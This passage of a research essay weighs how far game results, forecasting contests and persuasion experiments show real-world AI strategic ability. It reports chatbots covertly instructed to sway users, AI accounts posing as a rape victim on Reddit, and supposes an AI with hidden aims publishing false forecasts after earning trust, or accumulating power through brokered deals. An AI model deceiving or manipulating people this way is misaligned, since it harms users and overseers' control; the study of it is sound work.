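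Some of the evidence looks like role-play. Payne compares Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool to Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains by seeming irrational. But the briefing had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" style, and Gemini repeated that phrase when it explained itself.

The scoring may explain the lack of concessions. On each turn, territory generally shifted towards whichever side had escalated more, and a large enough lead ended the game, so refusing to back down may have been a strategic response to the rules. Running the same crises under a rule that rewarded restraint would help to separate strategy from imitation, since only a model that was responding to the rules, rather than imitating hawkish texts, would change course.

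Hawkish advice is dangerous to a government that follows it, whether the model worked it out or copied it. The distinction matters much more for predicting a superhuman strategist, because a system that only imitates may stay close to the level of the people it learned from. No people played in these games, so the games do not measure the models' skill against human leaders. Payne does cite a 2024 comparison in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

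### How games differ from the world

Five differences affect how far any of these results carry over to strategy outside games.

- Fixed rules mostly make games overstate what a strategist could do. Ataraxos trained under exactly the rules it later played by, but a firm that profits from a legal loophole can expect legislators to close it. The bias reverses for a strategist with enough influence to get the rules rewritten in its favour.
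- A clear score also makes games overstate it. Every finished game told Ataraxos whether it had won, while a minister who reforms the schools may wait fifteen years for results and then argue about what caused them. The overstatement is smaller for goals that are easy to count, such as making money.
- Unlimited practice is probably the largest source of overstatement. At one negotiation a day, 163 million of them would take about 450,000 years. But a system that talked to a million customers a day would have that many conversations in under six months, so practice is scarce for wars and takeovers and plentiful for sales and persuasion.
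- A closed set of moves makes games understate it. A Go program cannot bribe its opponent or offer to share the win. Real opponents have more options too, including switching the system off, but a larger choice of actions favours whoever is better at searching it. KataGo had serious blind spots on a board with only 361 points, and people and institutions probably have many more.
- Equal starts can bias the estimate in either direction. An even game overstates what a system with no money or legal standing could do, and understates what it could do with a government's budget and authority behind it.

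## Forecasting world events: is there room above the best people?

Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems, because their questions are about real elections, wars and interest rates. They test only one part of strategic ability, but they score people and AI systems on the same scale.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that machines beat people at chess largely because people think slowly, but that few real-world tasks depend so much on speed. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance, and that trained people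 already forecast almost as well as chance allows.

### The limit set by chance

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast on a yes-or-no question. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

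Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out beforehand. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error. Skill can shrink only the other term, so nobody can expect to average less than 0.21 on events like this one.

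Nobody can observe p, so a forecaster can be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and still be far from the limit. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, and seventy of them happen. If fifty of the events really had a 90% chance and the other fifty had a 50% chance, someone who could tell the two groups apart would get an average score of 0.17 instead of 0.21. The clearest sign that a forecaster has room to improve is that somebody else does better.

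### Bots against professionals

In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models had better Brier scores than the site's crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

Metaculus also runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten top bots, which are AI systems set up to research and answer forecasting questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives typical questions from early 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organisers choose the bots by their results on other questions and hide the professionals' forecasts from them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

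For each yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 80% and it happens, the bots score −29. If it doesn't happen, they score +69. An average of zero means the teams did equally well. The table combines the results that Wilson reports for each season.

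| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is like the professionals giving the actual outcome a 61% chance and the bots giving it 50%. A gap of 0.26 points is like the professionals giving it 50.13% and the bots 50%. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 about 94% of the time.

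Individual professionals stayed ahead of individual bots for longer. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in the summer four did. Metaculus found that in the spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the team worse. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from a professional lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2.

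### ForecastBench and the price on the screen

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July a system from the company Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above them on the market questions. Its lead could easily have been luck, and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

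Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute has to use statistics to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions up to two years later. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although earlier experiments found that teams forecast better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams in particular, so ForecastBench tests it less well than the Metaculus contest does.

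Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market's probability from ten days before the deadline, and one older model's forecasts followed these prices almost exactly. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out how much this matters. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on the deadline from the forecaster's, then converts the average difference to an index on which higher is better. The table gives scores for market questions in August 2026.

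| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | About 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

When the models weren't shown the price, they did hardly better than always answering 50%, and when they were shown it, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entrants, 442 did clearly worse than the price, and none did clearly better once Dominus corrected for the number of entrants tested. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters saw the price too, so the comparison is fair, but it mostly measures how much each side can add to a crowd's opinion.

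Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market's forecasts of American interest-rate decisions but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a forecaster who is always certain also scores better than the market whenever the likely outcome happens. With only about eight such decisions a year, it is hard to tell skill from overconfidence.

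### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. The leaderboard ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores. A peer score compares the logarithm of the probability an entrant gave to the actual outcome with the other entrants' average. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In September AI systems took the top two places. This was the first AI win, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

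This is weaker evidence than the team contest, although it got more news coverage. With so many entrants and so few questions, the winner needs luck as well as skill. The tournament also rewards entrants for answering every question and updating their forecasts promptly, which is easier for a bot than for someone with a job. Bots can't win the prize money, so Metaculus recommends the Cup to bot makers as a way to test their bots against people. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says such results are more like exhibition matches than stringent head-to-head contests.

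### Was the prediction right?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast world events meaningfully better than trained people. That has held so far, since by the summer of 2026 AI was doing about as well. But the results refute the belief that skilled people would keep a lasting lead. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and a year later judged that they were close.

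But we would also see a tie if AI were on its way past people. The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. It gained only one more by the summer, which is too small a change to distinguish a plateau from a pause or luck. If the bots stay within a few points of zero for the next two years, that will be good evidence for a limit near the human level, but the prediction will have failed if they lead by ten points for several seasons.

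Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a lead would be "meaningful", and they acknowledge that it isn't clear how much to allow for well-known human flaws such as poor calibration. Someone could explain away a moderate AI lead by pointing to those flaws, so the two sides should agree on how large a lead would count before the results come in.

De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If they come to rely on it for most of their judgments, a continuing tie between people and AI may show only that people can copy a good forecast. A fair test of the prediction would limit people to the "simple automated tools" it mentions.

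De Neufville gives some reasons to expect forecasting bots to keep improving. They still fail to read some web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes overconfident. They can also do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Better access to documents should improve the bots' forecasts when the answer depends on facts that few people have looked up. It won't help when the answer depends on a decision that nobody has made yet.

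### Alexander's estimate of the headroom

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters and a 30% chance that it will level off at or slightly above them.

In 2010 Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets' typical error in forecasting American sports and box-office revenue was only 3 to 6% smaller than that of simple statistical models. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves concludes that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI to become slightly better than the best people at forecasting, but not much better.

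Alexander answers that 3% is a larger gain than it sounds. One simple model of football games used only home advantage. Adding the teams' win-loss records reduced its error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market's error was another 0.4 points lower. So all the other information reflected in the market's forecasts reduced the error by half as much as the records did.

Sport is also unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Alexander estimates that sports markets beat the policy of always saying 50% by 0.04 Brier points, and that Metaculus professionals beat it by 0.13 on their questions. If the sports result had set a general limit, the professionals would already have far exceeded it. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their test on football games between winning and losing teams, and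 the markets still had only a small advantage over the model that used win-loss records. However, that result is little evidence about forecasts of elections or wars.

Alexander concludes from this exchange that we shouldn't expect miracles, but shouldn't rule out gains as large as those from earlier advances. He then asks how good the best possible AI would be if it improved on today's best forecasters by as much as each of three earlier advances did. His scale puts an average person at 0, Metaculus professionals at 35, the celebrated team Samotsvety at 40 to 50, and perfect foresight at 100. To illustrate the results, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and estimates what probability the AI would give it on average.

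| Earlier advance | AI's score | Its average forecast for the event | How often it picks the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 64% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% |
| From human chess champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% | About 74% |

The last column is our calculation from Alexander's averages, assuming that the AI is well calibrated and equally confident about every such event. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 64% to half of the events with a market probability of 50%, and 36% to the other half. Among the events that happen, 64% will come from the first half and 36% from the second, so its average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. A forecaster whose average is only four points above the market's can therefore be right nearly two times out of three on questions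 where the market probability is 50%. Alexander calls gains of this size exciting, and on this reading they are larger than his headline numbers suggest.

The table is still only a guess. Alexander worked out several points on the scale by rough arithmetic, partly with an AI's help, and chose the three comparisons because they were available. The chess comparison, which uses the handicap that a program can give a champion, is the weakest. The odds games show that this handicap depends greatly on the time limit and on training the program to exploit human mistakes, whereas someone forecasting an election has no opponent whose mistakes they can exploit.

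Headroom must also vary with the question. Alexander suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could almost settle whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws that future governments may pass. But such a question probably leaves more room for insight than a football game does.

Reeves doubts that we can learn much about AI in general from the contest. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If a machine failed to beat people at that game, it would not show that superintelligence is unlikely to matter. He expects AI eventually to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting. If he is right, a permanent tie would confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction without supporting their wider claim that people are near the limit in many areas. Their thesis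 also does not depend on their winning this contest. They emphasise external limits on AI's power in the AI as Normal Technology guide, and those limits could hold even if AI became an excellent forecaster.

### From accuracy to money

A small advantage in accuracy can make a lot of money for someone who uses it often. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports what two company founders told him. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people trade on the outcomes of events. The other said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both founders sell forecasts and neither figure was audited. Founders whose systems lost money also had less reason to talk about it at a conference.

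A modest advantage over ordinary traders, repeated very quickly, could produce the Kalshi figure. A trader who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of the available money each time would increase that money by about 0.5% per bet on average. After some 2,200 bets, or about 75 a week for seven months, the money would typically have multiplied 57,000 times, enough to turn $35 into $2 million. An AI system could easily research 75 bets a week, which a person would struggle to do. The profit therefore would not show that the system forecasts better than the best people.

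The example also leaves out what stops such growth. It has no trading fees and assumes that somebody will always take the other side of the bet, however large. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by as much again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. A professional trader who commented on Astral Codex Ten added that some prediction markets have buyers at 20% and sellers at 80%. A forecaster who correctly thinks the chance is 60% can't profit by accepting either price.

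AI forecasts could also matter a great deal without becoming more accurate, because they are cheap. Alexander asked one system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. Another system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. At $8 each, a ministry could buy ten thousand forecasts for $80,000, but it could not realistically hire superforecasters to answer that many questions. A strategist could use such a tool to recheck each step of a plan whenever the news changed.

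### Predicting events and causing them

A candidate who knows she has a 30% chance of winning still has to work out how to win. De Neufville thinks the harder problem may now be how to use accurate forecasts, since people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely. Forecasting contests seldom score those explanations. AI forecasts of what would happen under different policies would be more useful to a strategist, but they are harder to check because only one policy is tried.

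Chance limits how well anyone can forecast events, but a strategist can achieve more than that limit suggests by influencing them. Central bankers don't have to forecast their own interest-rate decision, because they make it. Even if AI never forecasts much better than Metaculus professionals, it could gain a large advantage by making some events certain. It would need money or authority to do so, and forecasting contests don't measure how well it could acquire either.

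Forecasts can change events. One reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that if a trusted AI predicted colds would soon become rare, building owners might decide not to install expensive air-cleaning equipment, and colds would stay common. Another worried that an AI system with hidden aims could publish false predictions to push governments towards decisions that suited it. Such a system would first need a reputation for accuracy, which it could earn by spending years making honest forecasts on questions that didn't affect its plans.

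## Persuasion in experiments and outside them

A strategist who wants to cause events usually has to persuade people. Persuasion is also the part of strategic ability where we can best compare AI's results in experiments with its results in the world. So far, the experimental results are much more impressive.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments that tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI system or a human without being told which, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and only the shift beyond that group's counted as persuasion.

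The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters could choose the topics and were paid to do research. The researchers also hired canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000. The table gives average shifts on the 100-point scale.

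| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation but became only one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect four points below the AI average.

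Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages narrowed the gap in persuasion more than coaching the humans did. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

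The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. Both percentages come from correlations between group averages, so they don't show why extra claims help. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

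AI's advantage in these conversations therefore seems to come mostly from speed. Some of it may come from the rules, which stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign office with good prepared answers could probably reduce this advantage.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, about three times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast was about persuading people to act against their own interests. This experiment barely tests it, because giving an extra 21p to charity harms few people.

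The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

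### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss whatever the researchers choose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

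After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue with some participants about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, it followed secret instructions to oppose each user's view of the policy whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

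If we treat people's answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise measure that combined three questions, the hidden arguments had an effect just large enough to distinguish from zero. The table gives that measure in standard deviations.

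| Group | Effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone whose chatbot had the secret instructions | 0.034 |
| Those who heard its argument at least once | 0.068 |
| Those who heard it and had a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| People who had one open conversation | 0.36 |

The second row divides the average effect on everyone, 0.034, by 0.51, because the instructions raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. This implies an effect about twice as large on those who heard it. The third row is less reliable because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

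Taken at face value, the rows divide the tenfold gap into three factors. Failing to deliver the message halved its effect, and the delay before the final survey roughly halved it again. The remaining factor of about two and a half probably reflects a weaker message, since the hidden argument took up 54 words in a typical conversation and the open one took up 212.

After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the biased group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, fewer than Velez and colleagues had expected. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%. They had chosen a subject that comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, whereas abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

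Users of the biased chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than other users rated the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study. A company that made its chatbot more biased would risk losing more customers.

But the experiment doesn't show that hidden persuasion fails whenever people discuss the topic. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with the same chatbot. For some of them, it had secret instructions to present social media favourably, and their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, with 0.10 remaining three weeks later. The instructions on basic income were also deliberately mild, allowing one brief mention per conversation. A company could train a model to be more persuasive rather than just instruct it, and could slant its answers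 on many subjects at once, though outsiders would then find the bias easier to detect.

### The 2026 midterms

If every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, we should be able to see the results. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for them in the American midterm elections and on social media and found almost nothing.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had produced a late swing. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted.

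Foreign influence operations did no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The advertisements are weak evidence about persuasive AI. In the experiments, an AI answered people's objections, but an AI-generated advertisement may use AI only to make the pictures. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 such advertisements by early September. The project found them through news reports, disclaimers and its own search for AI visuals and deepfakes (fabricated footage of real people). In the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz says its researchers catch obvious deepfakes and miss subtler uses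 of AI. If a campaign had an AI write and test a script and then filmed it with actors, the count would probably miss the advertisement. The Republican share may therefore reflect who likes deepfakes more than who used AI to persuade.

The polls can't settle the question either. They can be wrong because pollsters misjudge who will vote, and the last polls would already reflect any earlier persuasion. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. If only 1.7% of voters reply to the chatbots, those conversations can change the minds of at most 1.7% of the people a campaign texts, and a four-point polling error would easily hide an effect that small.

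The response rate is better evidence because it measures something the experiments left out. But it comes from one campaign, and it is hard to interpret without the response rate for texts from human volunteers, which voters also ignore. Not all campaigns use chatbots mainly to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but adopted chatbots to help voters feel that someone was listening.

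Thousands of people in Wisconsin exchanged messages with a chatbot before a state Supreme Court election, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Wisconsin voters conversed with an AI chatbot*. That shows some voters will talk to a chatbot, but not whether the conversations changed their minds. A campaign could test this by having the chatbot text a random half of its list and surveying everyone afterwards.

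OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught, and the first dates from 2024, before AI systems could beat champion debaters. Tadepalli also doubts that anonymous bot accounts on social media change anyone's mind. But a successful covert account would look like an ordinary person, so nobody would remember it as a bot. However, someone could use invisible successes to defend any claim about AI persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot has to put its persuasion into words, so auditors who regularly ask it the same questions could notice when its answers change.

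AI probably did not have a large effect on the 2026 elections, but an effect of half a point could have gone unnoticed. Tadepalli's conclusion that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world is broader than the evidence supports.

### Attention and trust

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants sign up, give the AI their attention and treat it as a trustworthy source by default. A political canvasser has to get someone to keep the door open before making any argument. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) similarly argues that most research forces people to see the message and so leaves out whether they regard AI outreach as legitimate.

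Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports their estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI conversations themselves cost almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because a campaign still has to pay for people's attention.

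Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a study of the 2024 American presidential election, a chat of about six minutes with an AI moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, even among people with strong party loyalties, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. This is much less than the 13 points in the policy experiments but more than video advertisements usually achieve. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. AI seems good at getting people to accept a message once they are listening.

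A test on Reddit supports this explanation. Members of its r/ChangeMyView community post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In an OpenAI evaluation, paid raters put arguments by the model GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of those written by people. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, and these reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. Here, unusually, AI did better outside the laboratory, in a place where people had come to hear arguments.

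The accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. A false identity can win trust that the speaker hasn't earned. Ethical rules prevent most researchers from testing such methods, so experiments may understate what a dishonest AI system could do.

Velez and colleagues note that persuasion experiments have shown larger effects than real campaigns for decades. The gap between experiments and the world is therefore not unique to AI. If the same obstacles reduce the influence of both AI and people, AI could remain more persuasive than people even though neither changes many minds.

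### Linch's four levels

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four rough levels:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating;
- the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in political conversation;
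- genuinely superhuman, meaning meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional in a broad ability that includes building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people, inventing ideologies and changing which subjects people are willing to think about. This rating is compatible with AI's victories over champion debaters because it covers much more than debating. An AI system could be the world's best at a 14-minute text conversation and still be mediocre at most of these other skills.

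The experiments support the upper end of Linch's range, but Linch gives more weight to an overall impression that AI persuasion is less common and less effective in the world than professional-level skill would suggest. Linch also thinks the donation result is overstated, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving.

The placement depends partly on what counts as skill. If we judge ability by its visible effects, we will underrate systems that people have barely used. But professionals such as salespeople are expected to find their own customers. Under Linch's definition, failing to get attention counts as a lack of skill, unless the system never had a fair chance to try.

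### Honest deals as a lower bound

All of these experiments tested arguments. A persuader can also make an offer, and the easiest way to convince people that something is in their interest is to find something that really is. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that this gives a lower bound on how persuasive an AI system could be. Even a system that never lied or exploited anyone's emotions could find actions that benefit both itself and the other person, then show that person true evidence of the benefit.

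Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post had little formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Senators received committee places largely by seniority, so many sat on committees they didn't especially want. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradeable. He also learned which senators needed campaign money, which needed a bill to pass and which only needed to be seen voting for it. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him because he could get them what they wanted.

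A broker is useful because many good trades involve more than two people. Suppose Senator A sits on Judiciary and wants Agriculture, B sits on Agriculture and wants Finance, and C sits on Finance and wants Judiciary. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, but a broker who knows what all three want can arrange a three-way trade that does satisfy everyone. The number of possible trades grows much faster than the number of people. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, and a million people form about 500 billion. An AI system could search far more of these combinations than Johnson could.

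The AI would need information about what people want, and some systems already collect it. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes campaign chatbots that talk to thousands of voters at once and record what each wants from a representative. Once a system had a reputation for solving problems, people would have reason to approach it and tell it more, so it would no longer have to compete for their attention.

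Such deals could be dangerous even though each is honest. Everyone who accepts one is better off, but together the deals may give the AI system more power than any of these people would like. One person who refuses loses the whole benefit of their deal and hardly slows the system down. People could therefore lose control even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is right and nobody is persuaded to act against their own interests.

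Binder's bound is only as high as the value of the available deals. An official who guards a power station may want nothing the system can offer, or may stand to lose more by breaking the law than any deal is worth. People also have to believe the system will keep its side of the bargain. Johnson held a central office in the Senate and had a vote of his own to trade. An AI system with no money or standing might have to begin with very small favours.

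Competition could also reduce its share of the gains, as rival brokers accept smaller cuts to win business. People might have their own AI systems compare offers and negotiate for them. Binder doubts that the competitors would stay evenly matched, because the system with the best deals would gain money and information that helped it find more good deals. None of the experiments above tested this, since their persuaders had nothing to trade. A direct test would have AI systems and experienced brokers arrange swaps among the same group of people, and count how many people each left better off.

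### What the gap implies for abilities no one has seen

Tadepalli thinks persuasion matters beyond politics because it is one of the few tasks without checkable answers for which test scores can be compared with real results. A forecast of the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument, based on the open conversation, would have been about ten times too high. That is a reason to distrust forecasts based on tests of negotiation or planning, but the right correction for those abilities may be quite different.

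The gap between persuasion in experiments and outside them may reflect a real limit. People ignore most strangers who want something from them, and a model can't persuade someone who doesn't read its messages. In that case response rates should stay low even as models improve. The same limit would apply to negotiation and coalition building, where the other side can refuse to meet.

This limit would not protect people who already consult an AI system. A minister who spends an hour each morning with an AI adviser is more like a participant in the debating experiment than like a voter who deletes a text. If leaders hand their judgment to models, as RAND fears, the experiments may be a better guide than the midterms to how AI would influence them.

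Slow adoption may also explain the gap. Campaigns were still experimenting with chatbots in 2026, and many had good reasons to be cautious. If slow adoption is the cause, the gap should narrow over the next few elections even if the models stay the same. But it can't explain the result of the eight-week experiment, because the participants were already using the chatbot and the researchers did everything they reasonably could to deliver the message.

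AI systems may also lack a skill that the experiments didn't require. Johnson spent years learning what senators wanted, while the AI persuaders talked with strangers for 15 minutes. Four weeks of ordinary use raised people's trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but nobody had trained it to build relationships. If building relationships is the missing skill, training could close the gap quickly, much as training on handicap games greatly improved Leela's play without a queen. It would take longer than Leela's training, because it takes months to find out whether a relationship has succeeded.

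To help separate these explanations, researchers could give AI systems and human professionals similar lists of strangers, the same budget and six months, and count everyone on the lists, including those who never reply. If both did badly, the limit on persuasion would probably be real. If the professionals did much better, AI would be missing a skill that they have. If AI won easily, the midterms would have been quiet mostly because campaigns had not yet learned how to use it.

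## Written scenarios and role-play exercises

Forecasting contests and persuasion experiments test one ability at a time. A scenario is a detailed account, with dates, of one way events could unfold. It combines several abilities and describes how everyone responds to them. In a tabletop exercise, people work out the responses by playing the governments, companies and AI systems. Scenarios and exercises record what people think would happen, so their value as evidence depends on how people produce them.

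### How a team wrote AI 2027

The best-known scenario about advanced AI is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, released in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research and improve until they far surpass people. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it "rigorously researched science fiction".

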